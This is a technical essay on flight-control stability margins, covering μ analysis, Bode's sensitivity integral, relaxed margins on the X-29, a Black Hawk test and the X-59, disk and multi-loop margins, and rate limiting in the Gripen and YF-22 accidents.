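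μ analysis checks whether any combination of modelling errors within stated limits could make the aircraft unstable. Engineers first decide how large each error could be. They then calculate the factor by which all the limits would have to be multiplied before some combination caused instability, and μ is 1 divided by that factor. Suppose the two feedback paths that together return 0.6 of a wave could each be up to 50 percent stronger than predicted. Both would have to be 67 percent stronger to cause an oscillation, which is 1.33 times the assumed limit, so μ at that frequency is 0.75. If μ is below 1 at all frequencies, no combination within the limits destabilises the model.

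NASA engineers extended the method to flexible aircraft under feedback control. According to Tech Briefs, a magazine that summarizes NASA technology, they include errors in the structure, aerodynamics, sensors and actuators, and adjust the sizes of these errors until the model accounts for the flight data. The magazine considers the resulting margins superior to gain and phase margins, which engineers cannot easily translate into flight conditions. Knowing that a loop has a 6 dB gain margin does not give a pilot a usable limit, such as a maximum airspeed.

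Calculated stability margins depend on which errors engineers allow to occur together. Burken (1992), in *Flight-determined stability analysis of multiple-input-multiple-output control systems*, compared predicted and measured margins for the roll and yaw controls of the X-29A. Calculations that allow every mathematically possible combination of errors can make an aircraft look less stable than it is, because some combinations are physically impossible. Allowing only realistic errors reduces this underestimate. Burken also tested the method on flights in which the gain from roll rate to the ailerons was 20 percent higher or lower than normal, a change of less than 2 dB.

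For flutter, flight tests help set the edge of the envelope directly. Engineers measure how the damping of each structural mode changes as the aircraft flies faster, and stop short of the speed at which the trend predicts instability. Tech Briefs gives the usual allowance for error as 15 percent, so if the trend predicted flutter at 575 knots, the edge of the envelope would be 500 knots. NASA's μ method can also combine the model with data from the flight in progress, so the prediction does not depend on the damping trend alone.

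*Ground and Flight Test Processes to Assure Aeroelastic/Aeroservoelastic Stability* (Harris and Chin, 2019) describes how test teams proceed when they expect a limit cycle, as on some F-16 and F-18 fighters with external stores. Before the flight, the team sets a limit at the largest vibration the structure can safely withstand. The aircraft accelerates to one test point, and the pilot breaks off if two or three successive oscillations exceed the limit. Otherwise the pilot holds the condition while engineers analyse the data, and goes on to the next point only when they give permission.

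Linear analysis is of limited help with limit cycles because it predicts destructive flutter at the speed where they begin. Flutter tests normally stop before structural damping falls below 3 percent, while limit cycle tests routinely continue at zero damping. Before testing below 3 percent damping, the team needs good reason to believe that the oscillation will stop growing. Harris and Chin suggest using detailed nonlinear analysis and wind tunnel tests of a model to examine what would limit it. They could not find out how the F-16 and F-18 programmes had justified testing below 3 percent.

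## What stability margin costs in performance

A controller with a higher gain corrects errors faster and lets gusts move the aircraft less, but it has less stability margin. With the bank-angle autopilot and its 0.26-second delay, a steady disturbance that would roll the aircraft at 3 degrees per second if unopposed makes it settle at an error of 3/w degrees, where the autopilot's commanded roll rate cancels the disturbance.

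With w = 3, the error is 1 degree and the margins are 6 dB and 45 degrees. Raising w to 4.5 cuts the error to 0.67 degrees, but the margins fall to 2.5 dB and 22.5 degrees. Lowering w to 1.5 raises the margins to 12 dB and 67.5 degrees and doubles the error to 2 degrees.

Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy calculated the same trade-off in *What's New is What's Old* for a reaction wheel, a motor-driven wheel that turns a satellite by changing speed. They varied the controller's bandwidth, which is roughly the highest frequency at which the controller works well.

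| Bandwidth, relative to nominal | Gain margin | Phase margin | Largest amplification of a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.1 dB | 61° | 1.34 |
| 75% | 10.4 dB | 53° | 1.58 |
| 100% | 7.8 dB | 44° | 1.92 |
| 125% | 5.7 dB | 35° | 2.43 |
| 150% | 4.0 dB | 26° | 3.29 |

The faster designs suppressed slow disturbances by 5 to 10 dB more, but they also amplified disturbances between 1 and 2 radians per second more strongly (last column).

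### Bode's integral

No controller can avoid this amplification altogether. The factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance is the sensitivity, S = 1/(1 + L). Feedback helps at frequencies where the size of S is below 1 and makes matters worse where it is above 1. Bode's work of 1945 included a law for the total over all frequencies, which later authors extended to unstable systems:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π (Re p₁ + Re p₂ + …).

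Here ω is the frequency in radians per second, j is the square root of −1 and ln is the natural logarithm. Each p is an unstable pole of the loop, so without feedback some deviation grows as e^(pt), where t is time. Re(p), the real part of p, is the rate of growth, and p is complex if the deviation also oscillates. The law applies if the loop gain falls faster than 1/ω at high frequencies.

For a stable aircraft with a stable controller, Bode's sensitivity integral is zero, so any reduction in disturbances at some frequencies requires an equal amount of amplification at others, measured on a logarithmic scale. For an unstable aircraft the integral is positive, so the amplification has to exceed the reduction.

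In the 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) compares the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. The dirt stands for amplification. Spreading it thinly enough over high frequencies to do no harm would require the loop to follow a precise curve where nobody knows the aircraft's behaviour well. Practically all of the amplification therefore has to fit within what Stein calls the available bandwidth, the range of frequencies in which engineers can rely on the loop's behaviour.

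Suppose a stable aircraft has an available bandwidth of 10 radians per second, and its controller halves all disturbances below 2 radians per second. If the resulting amplification is spread evenly between 2 and 10 radians per second, the controller amplifies disturbances in that range by a factor of 1.19. The crossover frequency lies in that range, and a sensitivity of 1.19 at crossover corresponds to a phase margin of 50 degrees. If the controller instead reduces the slow disturbances to a tenth, the amplification rises to 1.78 and the phase margin falls to 33 degrees.

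If the aircraft instead has an unstable pole at 1 radian per second, a deviation doubles every 0.7 seconds. Just halving the slow disturbances then requires an amplification of 1.76, which again leaves a phase margin of 33 degrees. The instability reduces the margin as much as the far better disturbance rejection did in the stable aircraft.

A controller can perform better with less bandwidth than the margins allow. The original controller for SORCE, a NASA satellite for measuring sunlight, had the highest bandwidth that left margins of about 8 dB and 45 degrees. Much of the satellite's pointing error came from star tracker noise at frequencies that the feedback amplified. According to Ruth and colleagues, halving the bandwidth raised the margins to about 15 dB and 60 degrees and improved the pointing. The trade-off is harder for an aircraft that needs a fast controller to stay in the air.

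### The X-29

Grumman built two X-29 research aircraft with forward-swept wings. The lift acted ahead of the centre of gravity, so if the nose rose, the extra lift pushed it up further. The designers accepted this instability because an aircraft balanced this way doesn't need its tail to push down against the wing's lift. They wanted this benefit mainly near and above the speed of sound, where the aircraft was only slightly unstable. At lower speeds the lift acted further forward, which made the aircraft much more unstable.

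At some flight conditions the X-29 had an unstable pole at 6 radians per second, so a pitch deviation would double in 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying it without a computer to balancing a stick about a foot long. He puts the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second, based mainly on fuselage bending and the computers' sampling rate.

To find the best achievable margin, Stein assumed a simple shape for the sensitivity. It rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, the limit of good performance, and stays at a peak value M up to the available bandwidth, Ωₐ. Above Ωₐ it equals 1. The rising part contributes Ω₁(ln M − 1) to Bode's integral and the flat part contributes (Ωₐ − Ω₁) ln M. Setting the sum equal to πp and solving for M gives

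M = exp[(πp + Ω₁) / Ωₐ].

For the X-29, p is 6, Ω₁ is 3 and Ωₐ is 40 radians per second, so M is about 1.7. If the crossover lies on the flat part, the phase margin is 2 arcsin(1/(2M)), or 34 degrees. The same formula, with Ω₁ held at 3, shows how the phase margin depends on the aircraft and its hardware.

| Unstable pole (rad/s) | Available bandwidth 20 rad/s | Available bandwidth 40 rad/s | Available bandwidth 80 rad/s |
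|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37° | 47° | 53° |
| 4 | 27° | 40° | 49° |
| 6 | 19° | 34° | 45° |

A designer can increase the phase margin by departing from the flat shape and lowering the sensitivity at the crossover frequency. The sensitivity then has to be higher elsewhere, which usually reduces the gain margin. Stein also calculated a version with smooth corners that a real controller could reproduce, and its largest phase margin was 35 degrees, below the 45 degrees that the military specification required.

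Several design teams worked on the X-29, and none found a controller that met the specification. Their software optimised the controller but did not show them that the aircraft itself was the obstacle. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) quotes a passage of the lecture in which Stein recalls that the teams argued for years about what one or another of them was doing wrong. The X-29 eventually flew because the programme received special relief from the specification.

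NASA then measured the loop's frequency response in flight. According to *Dynamic stability and handling qualities tests on a highly augmented, statically unstable airplane*, engineers could calculate it on the ground from telemetry while clearing the X-29 for a wider range of flight conditions. Stein compared his calculated loop with two flight measurements, made with slightly different control gains. He found the match remarkably close, which suggests that the phase margin in flight was near the predicted 35 degrees.

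Grauer's calculations from detailed linear models of the X-29 give a similar figure at the most unstable condition.

| Controller and speed | Unstable pole (rad/s) | Gain margin, decrease | Gain margin, increase | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, Mach 0.26 | 1.5 | 9.6 dB | 13.5 dB | 49° |
| Digital, Mach 0.70 | 2.9 | 8.6 dB | 8.1 dB | 45° |
| Digital, Mach 0.90 | 5.1 | 6.8 dB | 5.0 dB | 35° |
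| Analog backup, Mach 0.90 | 5.2 | 4.3 dB | 6.4 dB | 35° |

At Mach 0.90 both controllers have less than 45 degrees of phase margin, and each has less than 6 dB of gain margin in one direction. The digital controller meets the standard margins at the two lower speeds, so the X-29 needed relief from them in only part of its flight envelope.

Grauer also found that Stein had correctly estimated the available bandwidth but misidentified what limited it. The fuselage's first bending mode was at about 70 radians per second, not 40, and the computers sampled fast enough. The limit came from the actuators, which began to lag at about 20 radians per second, and from a filter in the controller that made up for some of this lag. The available bandwidth therefore depends on the controller's design as well as the hardware.

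This weakens the calculation as a prediction. An engineer who started from the actuators' 20 radians per second would have expected a phase margin of only 19 degrees. Grauer concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for setting design limits. Stein's rule of thumb, that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, is still useful as a quick warning, and the X-29 fell short of it with a ratio of less than seven.

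### A helicopter with relaxed margins

The X-29 flew with less than the standard margin, but its designers had little choice. The U.S. Army studied a case in which designers could meet the standard but might prefer not to. Flight tests of a new digital control system for the CH-47F Chinook, a large transport helicopter, had suggested that a helicopter could handle well with margins below 6 dB and 45 degrees. Designers of other Army systems, including new control laws for the Apache, had compared faster and slower controllers but always kept the standard margins.

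*Achieving the Best Compromise between Stability Margins and Disturbance Rejection Performance* (Mansur, Lusardi and colleagues, 2009) reports the first in-flight pilot ratings of what a helicopter gains when its designers give up stability margin for better disturbance rejection. The test aircraft was RASCAL, a JUH-60A Black Hawk with reprogrammable fly-by-wire controls.

The control system compared the helicopter's motion with a model of the response the pilot should feel. A separate part of the computer calculated the control movements needed to produce that response, and feedback corrected the remaining error. The engineers could therefore change the feedback gains and leave the response to the pilot's stick almost the same. Any difference a pilot noticed would mostly be in how the helicopter reacted to disturbances.

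The engineers corrected their model's gain and delay to fit flight data as well as possible. They first checked the corrected model against flights with an initial set of gains.

| Axis | Gain margin, predicted | Gain margin, in flight | Phase margin, predicted | Phase margin, in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 11.4 dB | 9.2 dB | 48.9° | 49.8° |
| Roll | 7.3 dB | 7.0 dB | 54.6° | 53.4° |
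| Yaw | 13.2 dB | 5.5 dB | 56.1° | 47.1° |

The predictions were good in roll and pitch, except that the predicted gain margin in pitch was 2.2 dB too high. The large error in yaw came from an aircraft motion that the model left out. Mansur and colleagues considered the predicted yaw phase margin reliable as long as the yaw crossover frequency stayed below 4.5 radians per second.

The engineers then used a computer program to optimise two families of controllers whose requirements differed only in the margins. One family needed at least 6 dB of gain margin and 45 degrees of phase margin, and the other needed at least 4 dB and 35 degrees. The shared requirements covered handling, damping, actuator limits and unwanted motion in other axes. The program adjusted 13 gains freely while the engineers raised the required disturbance rejection and crossover frequency in equal steps.

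The standard family could go up four steps before it violated the margin requirement, and the relaxed family could go up six. At higher steps the actuators moved more, and the system came closer to the point where their speed limits could contribute to pilot-induced oscillation. For the flight test, the engineers chose the standard controller at step two and the relaxed controller at step five to make the difference easier to notice. In simulation, the relaxed controller returned the helicopter to level noticeably faster after a roll disturbance, but overshot more.

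Two pilots flew five manoeuvres with each controller and with the initial gains. The engineers changed controllers between manoeuvres, varied the order and, as far as they could, kept the pilots from knowing which one was active. The pilots could also repeat the first controller after flying the third, so that practice would not favour the later ones. The table gives the average ratings for the two optimised designs on the Cooper-Harper scale, where lower is better.

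| Manoeuvre | Standard margins | Relaxed margins |
|---|---|---|
| Precision hover | 3 | 4 |
| Turn while hovering | 3 | 2.5 |
| Sideways move to a new position | 3.25 | 4 |
| Accelerate, then stop | 3 | 4 |
| Vertical climb and descent | 3 | 3 |

A one-point difference matters here because a rating of 3 means the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement, while a 4 means its deficiencies warrant improvement. The pilots found the standard design "more comfortable and natural" and said it was easier to fly aggressively. They said the relaxed design felt more nervous and that they tended to over-control it. In the turn, where the relaxed design had the better average rating, they still called the standard design more predictable, though they noticed more drift with it.

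In one pair of sideways runs, the same pilot finished about 2 seconds sooner with the standard design, though both runs met the 18-second target. The two designs tied in the vertical manoeuvre, which is unsurprising because their vertical controls were the same.

With only two pilots, one pilot changing a rating by two points can shift the average by one point. The five manoeuvres tested how precisely the pilots could place the helicopter, and none isolated its behaviour in gusts, where better disturbance rejection should help most. A long hover in turbulent air, with the pilot's hands mostly off the controls, might have favoured the relaxed design.

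The two controllers also differed in more than their margin requirement. The standard controller was two steps below its family's limit, and the relaxed one was one step below its own. A standard controller at step four would have reacted more sharply to disturbances, and the pilots might have found it nervous too. Their ratings are evidence against that particular exchange of margin for disturbance rejection, but they do not show that a helicopter handles badly whenever its phase margin is below 45 degrees.

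It is also uncertain whether the standard design had its full margins in flight, because the program enforced the 6 dB requirement using a model that had overestimated the initial yaw gain margin by 7.7 dB. The flight margins in the table are for the initial gains, so they do not show how much margin either optimised design had.

The result is still useful for the Army's question. The CH-47F tests had suggested that handling could be a reason to relax the requirement, but on this helicopter the pilots generally preferred the design with more margin. The CH-47F result may also be right, since it came from a different aircraft and control system.

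### The X-59 and lower margins for one mission

NASA's X-59, a supersonic aircraft designed to make a quieter sonic boom, is a recent example of relief from the standard margins. It is about half as unstable as the X-29, with an unstable pole of up to 3.1 radians per second. But its long structure begins to bend at about 33 radians per second, roughly half the X-29's frequency, so its controller has a narrower frequency range to work in.

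The X-59 project began with the margins in the general military specifications. As its simulation became more accurate, engineers found those margins hard to meet in parts of the flight envelope. They reasoned that the standard values have to cover the whole life of a military aircraft, and derived lower ones for the X-59 and its mission.

Grauer examined 203 flight conditions with the loading that made the aircraft most unstable in pitch. The smallest margins were about 5 dB and 40 degrees over much of the envelope and lower in places, which he judged acceptable. He also checked the margins at both the sensors and the actuators, used methods that vary several loops together, and found no sudden loss of robustness.

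The argument from the aircraft's mission has some force. Part of a 6 dB margin covers wear, differences between aircraft of the same type and years of small modifications. A single research aircraft has no such differences, and its engineers can closely monitor wear and modifications. The X-29s made 374 flights between 1984 and 1992, far fewer than a fleet of fighters would make. None of this reduces the errors in the aerodynamic model, which may be larger for an unusual aircraft.

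### Who may accept a lower margin

Tailoring is an agreed change to a specification for one programme. Depending on the aircraft and the stage of the programme, the buying office, the military airworthiness authority or the civil regulator can accept a lower margin. The X-29's 35-degree phase margin and the helicopter's 4 dB gain margin would both have been above the 50 percent floor in MIL-F-9490D.

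In each case someone other than the designer decides, which matters because the designer benefits from a smaller margin. The evidence should address the errors that the margin was meant to cover. Flight measurements are strong evidence because they replace a predicted margin with a measured one at the conditions tested. A short service life or a restricted flight envelope also helps, if the operator keeps to it. Good pilot ratings show that the aircraft handles well as it is, but they are weak evidence of how it would behave if its gain changed by 4 dB.

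Designers requesting relief from a margin requirement can use Bode's integral to show that no controller will meet it with the proposed airframe and hardware, which can save them years of argument. This does not show that a lower margin is safe. If 45 degrees of phase margin is necessary and only 35 is possible, that is a reason to change the aircraft.

Ruth and colleagues recommend this for very unstable vehicles, and list faster sampling, faster actuators and tighter control of the centre of gravity among the options. They calculated how little a controller can do by itself. For a vehicle with an unstable pole at 7.3 radians per second, their design tolerated a 10.3 dB decrease in gain or a 6.7 dB increase. With the pole at 12.9 radians per second and a similar bandwidth, those margins fell to 4.3 and 4.7 dB, and there was almost no freedom left to improve either. Designers can easily act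 on such a calculation only if they make it before they fix the shape of the aircraft. The X-29 teams found the problem late in the design, when relaxing the margin requirement was much easier than building a new airframe.

Without exceptions, the X-29 could not have flown as designed unless the Air Force had lowered the requirement for every aircraft. Exceptions let the standard stay at 6 dB and 45 degrees for the many aircraft that can meet it. But they weaken the standard if they become routine, or if the only evidence supporting them comes from the same model whose errors the margin is supposed to cover. The X-29 and X-59 are research aircraft with unusual shapes, so their exceptions are a poor precedent for a production fighter.

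Exceptions can also supply evidence about whether a smaller margin would be enough, which the Air Force lacked in 1975. Years of flights with a measured phase margin of 35 degrees can provide that evidence if the operator records every oscillation and the margin at the time. The X-29 made only a few hundred flights, which is too few to settle the question for a fleet.

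## Failures that separate gain and phase margins do not exclude

An aircraft with 6 dB of gain margin and 45 degrees of phase margin can still become unstable after much smaller changes in gain and phase if both change together. The two margins also provide little information about the effects of changes in several loops at once, actuators reaching their top speed, or a pilot reinforcing an oscillation while trying to stop it.

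### Gain and phase together

The bank-angle autopilot that just meets both requirements is a convenient test case. Multiply its gain by k and add φ degrees of lag. The crossover frequency rises by the factor k, so the delay now causes 45k degrees of lag there, and the loop becomes unstable when

45k + φ = 90.

| Rise in gain | Added lag that makes the loop unstable |
|---|---|
| 0 dB | 45° |
| 1 dB | 40° |
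| 2.5 dB | 30° |
| 4.5 dB | 14° |
| 6 dB | 0° |

If the gain rises by a third (2.5 dB), 30 degrees of added lag is enough to make this loop unstable. The loop is unstable for half of all combinations in which the gain rises by a factor of up to 2 and the lag increases by up to 45 degrees.

Real errors usually affect gain and phase together. Seiler and colleagues compare measurements from many hard disk drives with the simple model that engineers use to design the drives' controllers. The model is accurate at low frequencies, but at higher frequencies the drives differ from it in both gain and phase.

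The disk margin measures how much of both a loop can tolerate. It treats the error as a complex factor f that multiplies L, so the size of f is the change in gain and its angle is the change in phase. In the most common version,

f = (2 + δ) / (2 − δ),

where δ is any complex number smaller in size than α. All these values of f together fill a disk that contains the nominal value, 1. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable for every f in the disk, and engineers can calculate it from the sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L):

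α = 1 / max |S − ½|.

A disk margin of α guarantees that the loop stays stable if the gain alone rises or falls by a factor of up to (2 + α)/(2 − α), or if the phase alone changes by up to 2 arctan(α/2). For the bank-angle loop α is 0.56, which guarantees 5.0 dB or 31 degrees. Both are less than the true separate margins because the disk must also cover simultaneous changes in gain and phase. The nearest destabilizing combination is a gain rise of 3.9 dB with 19 degrees of lag, at 4.7 radians per second.

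Seiler and colleagues also describe skewed disks, which allow more change in one direction than the other. One of them gives the modulus margin. For the bank-angle loop, with x as the frequency divided by the crossover frequency,

|1 + L|² = 1 − 2 sin(πx/4)/x + 1/x².

This is smallest at x = 1.65, where it equals 0.20, which gives the modulus margin of 0.45 found earlier.

Some loops tolerate much less simultaneous change in gain and phase than their separate margins suggest. The loop with 11 dB of upper gain margin and 29 degrees of phase margin becomes unstable if its gain rises by 1.8 dB and its lag by 23 degrees. Seiler and colleagues also constructed an extreme loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees and a stable gain range from 0.2 to 2.1 times nominal, which satisfies ±6 dB and ±45 degrees. Its Nyquist curve passes about 0.12 from −1, and a 10 percent rise in gain combined with 5 degrees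 of added lag destabilises the loop.

Seiler and colleagues point out that designers who worked with graphs used simple controllers, which had too few adjustable parameters to produce such a loop. An optimiser tuning a complicated controller can improve both margins while making the loop less robust to simultaneous changes in gain and phase. The two margins were therefore a safer requirement when the Air Force specified them in 1975 than they are for a designer who uses them as an optimiser's only robustness targets.

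### Exclusion regions

Flight control engineers often plot loop gain in decibels against phase on a Nichols chart, where the point −1 lies at 0 dB and −180 degrees. Separate margins of 6 dB and 45 degrees keep the loop's curve from crossing a plus sign centred on that point, with arms extending 6 dB up and down and 45 degrees to each side. An exclusion region also covers the space between the arms, and the curve must stay outside all of it. Seiler and colleagues cite a 2001 paper that used such regions to assess flight control systems.

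Whether the bank-angle loop passes depends on the shape of the exclusion region. The loop touches two tips of the plus sign but stays outside a diamond drawn through all four, so it would pass with a diamond-shaped region. The region for a disk margin of 0.67, which guarantees 6 dB in both directions, is rounder, and the loop would fail with it even though it extends only 37 degrees to each side. A symmetric disk that guarantees 45 degrees must also guarantee 7.7 dB, so none corresponds to exactly 6 dB and 45 degrees.

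Engineers can also calculate the disk margin at each frequency. In another example from Seiler and colleagues, a loop with a resonance near 10 radians per second has small margins around its crossover and near the resonance. Engineers can compare the margin in each region with the model error they expect there, which they cannot do with a single number for the whole loop.

### Several loops at once

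The military specification varies one path at a time, and the earlier example of two paths driving one surface lost about 3 dB of margin when both grew together. Much worse cases exist. Seiler and colleagues use a simplified spinning satellite with two control inputs. If the gain of the first loop changes by a fraction a and the gain of the second by a fraction b, the motion of the controlled satellite follows from

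s² + (2 + a + b)s + (1 + a + b + 101ab) = 0.

The satellite is stable when both brackets are positive. With b = 0, the second bracket is 1 + a, so the first gain can rise without limit or fall almost to zero. The same is true of the second gain when a = 0. Each loop also has a phase margin of 90 degrees, so both would easily pass the military requirement.

If one gain rises by 10 percent and the other falls by 10 percent, the second bracket becomes 1 − 1.01 = −0.01 and the satellite is unstable. An aircraft with roll and yaw loops coupled as strongly would also become unstable if, for example, its ailerons were slightly more effective than predicted and its rudder slightly less.

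A multi-loop disk margin lets the factor in each loop vary independently within its own disk. For the satellite, the guaranteed margin is only about 10 percent gain variation, or 0.9 dB, and only about 5 percent if the sensor signals may vary too. Seiler and colleagues also analysed a more ordinary model, a pitch controller for an aircraft. The guaranteed gain margin was 7.1 dB with errors only in the command to the control surface, but fell to 3.8 dB when they added independent errors in the vertical force and the pitching moment.

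The calculated margin depends heavily on which errors the analysis allows. Emami-Naeini and Kosut (2012), in *The Generalized Nyquist Criterion and Robustness Margins with Applications*, found a phase margin of 38.5 degrees for a drone's roll and yaw control, assuming that every loop changes by the same amount. A common estimate that assumes much less about the errors gave 13 to 14 degrees, or 20 to 26 after rescaling to make it less conservative.

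Emami-Naeini and Kosut call their figure exact, which it is for equal changes. They acknowledge that it does not cover arbitrary ones and recommend using it alongside μ analysis. Although a pessimistic estimate can reduce performance, assuming that two errors always change together can hide an instability. In the spinning satellite, for example, equal changes give a second bracket of 1 + 2a + 101a², which is positive for every a, so an analysis of equal gain changes would miss the problem completely.

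### Optimal control without margins

Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, describe how control theorists stopped paying attention to margins and later returned to them. After 1959, many academics worked on methods that produced stable or even optimal controllers if the model was accurate enough. The best known was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which extends the controllers that Kalman analysed in 1964 to systems with random noise. By 1975, most doctoral students in the field no longer studied the older methods of Nyquist and Bode.

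The first realistic applications were disappointing. In a classified study's nonlinear simulation, an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader fighter concluded that engineers would have to modify the theoretical design with common sense. Howard Rosenbrock and P. D. McMorran had warned in 1971 that the theory left out an essential requirement, an adequate margin for changes of loop gain "in all combinations". According to Safonov and Fan, nobody had acted on the warning, and engineers kept checking one loop at a time.

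In 1975 P. K. Wong showed that Kalman's guarantee on gain holds for several loops even when all their gains change at once. The following year Safonov and Michael Athans showed the same for the 60-degree guarantee on phase. Both results still require the controller to measure every state variable.

Aircraft rarely have a sensor for every quantity the controller uses. An LQG controller estimates the unmeasured ones with a Kalman filter, which simulates the aircraft in flight and corrects the simulation with the available measurements. In 1978 John Doyle showed with a counterexample that adding the filter can make the gain and phase margins arbitrarily small.

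His example was an unstable system with two changing quantities, of which the controller measures one. Let c be the gain of the optimal controller, d the gain of the filter, and m the true effectiveness of the actuator divided by its value in the model. The system can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)cd > 0.

Both gains are always greater than 4 in this system, so a 6.25 percent increase in the actuator's effectiveness, about 0.5 dB, always destabilises it. If the designer penalises errors heavily and designs the filter for large disturbances, c and d might both be 10, and a 1 percent increase is enough to destabilise the system. The filter predicts the effect of each command using the model's value for the actuator's effectiveness, so its estimates are wrong whenever the real actuator is more or less effective than modelled.

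Doyle's result shows that a controller with a Kalman filter is not guaranteed good margins. Some may still have them, and a designer can calculate the margins in each case. "Optimal" described performance on the model, so an optimal controller could have almost no tolerance for errors in the model. In 1979 Doyle published another counterexample, this time to the practice of checking one loop at a time, and in 1982 he introduced μ.

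### Why designers resisted the new measures

The robustness measures that received most attention in this period were based on the return difference, 1 + L. For a single loop, the minimum magnitude of the return difference is the modulus margin. For several loops, L is a matrix, and the smallest singular value of the return difference is used instead.

The modulus margin cannot guarantee more than 6 dB of gain reduction. The loop gain approaches zero at high frequencies, so the Nyquist curve ends at the origin, 1 unit from −1, and the modulus margin is at most 1. A circle of radius 1 around −1 reaches only to −2, and halving the gain would move a point on the curve at −2 onto −1. By the same argument, the inverse return difference, 1 + 1/L, cannot guarantee a gain increase of more than a factor of 2 if the loop gain is very high at some frequencies, because 1/L is close to zero there.

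These are upper limits, and ordinary designs fall well below them. A modulus margin of 0.45 guarantees that the bank-angle loop tolerates a gain reduction of 3.2 dB and a gain increase of 5.2 dB. The loop actually tolerates any reduction and an increase of 6 dB.

Sobel, Chung and Shapiro (1983), of the Lockheed California Company, reported that flight control designers would not accept such margins because they expected at least 6 dB in both directions. They illustrated the problem with models of a commercial transport and a fighter, each with two control inputs. The designers' complaint was reasonable, since the formula could make a good aircraft appear to fail. But the designers were also comparing a margin guaranteed for many simultaneous errors with one measured for a single error at a time, and the guaranteed margin is normally smaller even for the same aircraft.

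The symmetric disk margin removes the 6 dB limit because its guaranteed gain range grows equally in both directions and has no upper bound. This also makes it easier to compare with the familiar numbers. The FAA's 2024 guidance on structural stability still sets separate gain and phase margins for one loop at a time. The European space handbook sets no minimum modulus margin, and Grauer's multi-loop analysis of the X-59 was a check in addition to the basic margins.

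### Actuators at their speed limit

All the measures so far assume that L does not depend on the size of the motion. This assumption fails when an actuator reaches its maximum speed. At 1 Hz, the earlier actuator with a maximum speed of 40 degrees per second can follow a sine wave of up to 6.4 degrees either side of neutral. When the command is about twice that size or more, the surface always moves at full speed, in a triangle wave that reaches 10 degrees each way however large the command is.

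The surface reverses only when the returning command meets it. For a command of amplitude A degrees, the resulting lag is arccos(10/A).

| Commanded movement | Lag from the speed limit | Change in gain |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ±6.4° | 0° | 0 dB |
| ±12.5° | 37° | −3.8 dB |
| ±14.1° | 45° | −4.8 dB |
| ±20° | 60° | −7.8 dB |
| ±30° | 71° | −11.4 dB |

A test with small movements would therefore show no effect, but a command of about 14 degrees adds as much lag as the whole phase margin requirement. In the bank-angle loop, the lower gain makes up for this lag by moving the crossover to a lower frequency, where the delay matters less. An unstable aircraft needs a minimum gain to stay in the air, so the lost gain and the added lag are both harmful.

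Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at Saab, describe rate limiting in the JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter with an unstable airframe. The control system of such an aircraft typically provides a phase margin of 45 degrees. Its software limits how fast the commands to the hydraulic actuators can change, so that the actuators do not reach their own rate limit, but the software limit also causes lag. They write that a saturated limiter drastically reduces the stability margins and raises the risk of pilot-induced oscillation.

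### The pilot closes another loop

A margin requirement treats the pilot's stick movements as external commands. In a precise task, the pilot watches the aircraft's response and corrects it, which adds a feedback loop around the whole aircraft. Suppose the stick commands a roll rate, and the pilot and aircraft together have a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the pilot corrects bank errors with a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, the outer loop has a phase margin of 30 degrees and a gain margin of 1.5. A pilot who corrects 50 percent more strongly causes a sustained oscillation with a period of 1.4 seconds.

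No specification can fix the pilot's gain, which rises with stress and the difficulty of the task. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (Statens haverikommission, 1993), the Swedish accident investigation authority's report on a Gripen crash, explains that during a pilot-induced oscillation the pilot reacts by reflex and cannot stop it by willpower. The remedy is to let go of the stick. The report lists delays, abrupt changes in gain, slack in the stick, and limits on the position and speed of the control surfaces among the possible causes.

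Speed limits are especially dangerous because the pilot gets little warning. A book from the National Academies Press puts oscillations caused by speed or position limits in Category II and those with more complicated nonlinear causes in Category III. In both categories, the aircraft's behaviour can change suddenly. Larger corrections then cause more lag, which leads to still larger corrections.

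### The YF-22 and JAS 39 accidents

The first Gripen prototype crashed in February 1989 after it began to swing violently from side to side, and it rolled over several times on the ground. The Los Angeles Times' *Prototype Jet's Crash Renews Debate on Sweden Funding Costly Project* reported that the chief investigator saw no sign of pilot error. According to *The Gripen*, a history of the aircraft by the Swedish aviation museum Aeroseum, the investigations found that the pilot and the control system had ended up working against each other.

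In 1992 a YF-22, a prototype of the American F-22, crashed during a planned go-around, in which the pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. Dornheim (1992) reported the Air Force investigators' findings in *Report Pinpoints Factors Leading to YF-22 Crash*. The pilot was using the afterburner, and the system that swivels the engine nozzles to help control pitch was active. The aircraft began to oscillate in pitch at 175 knots, 40 feet above the ground. The investigators concluded that it was in a condition very prone to pilot-induced oscillation.

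The second Gripen crash, on 8 August 1993, is the best documented. The aircraft was the first delivered to the Swedish air force and had flown 40 hours. At a display over Stockholm, the pilot, who had also survived the 1989 crash, made a tight turn at about 300 kilometres per hour. To level the wings, he briefly moved the stick fully right and also forward. The aircraft rolled about 20 degrees too far. When he corrected this, the nose rose unexpectedly and he pushed the stick forward. After two oscillations in roll and pitch, he pulled back, the aircraft stalled with its nose very high, and he ejected. The aircraft fell beside a bridge, and about 15 people reported injuries, most minor.

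Statens haverikommission attributes both Gripen accidents to deficiencies in the control system. In the second accident, the control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and the pilot heard the warning for this about 2.2 seconds after the first surface reached the limit. Engineers had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms, without analysing how the delay would affect each one.

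Saab had already studied the effect in simulations by increasing the turbulence until the pilots drove the surfaces to their limits. When the four wing surfaces averaged more than about 2 percent of the task at maximum speed, the pilots gave Cooper-Harper ratings worse than 8, which means they could barely keep control. The simulator also made the aircraft look safer than it was. In comparable landings, three pilots moved the stick between 1.4 and 5.5 times as much in flight as in the simulator.

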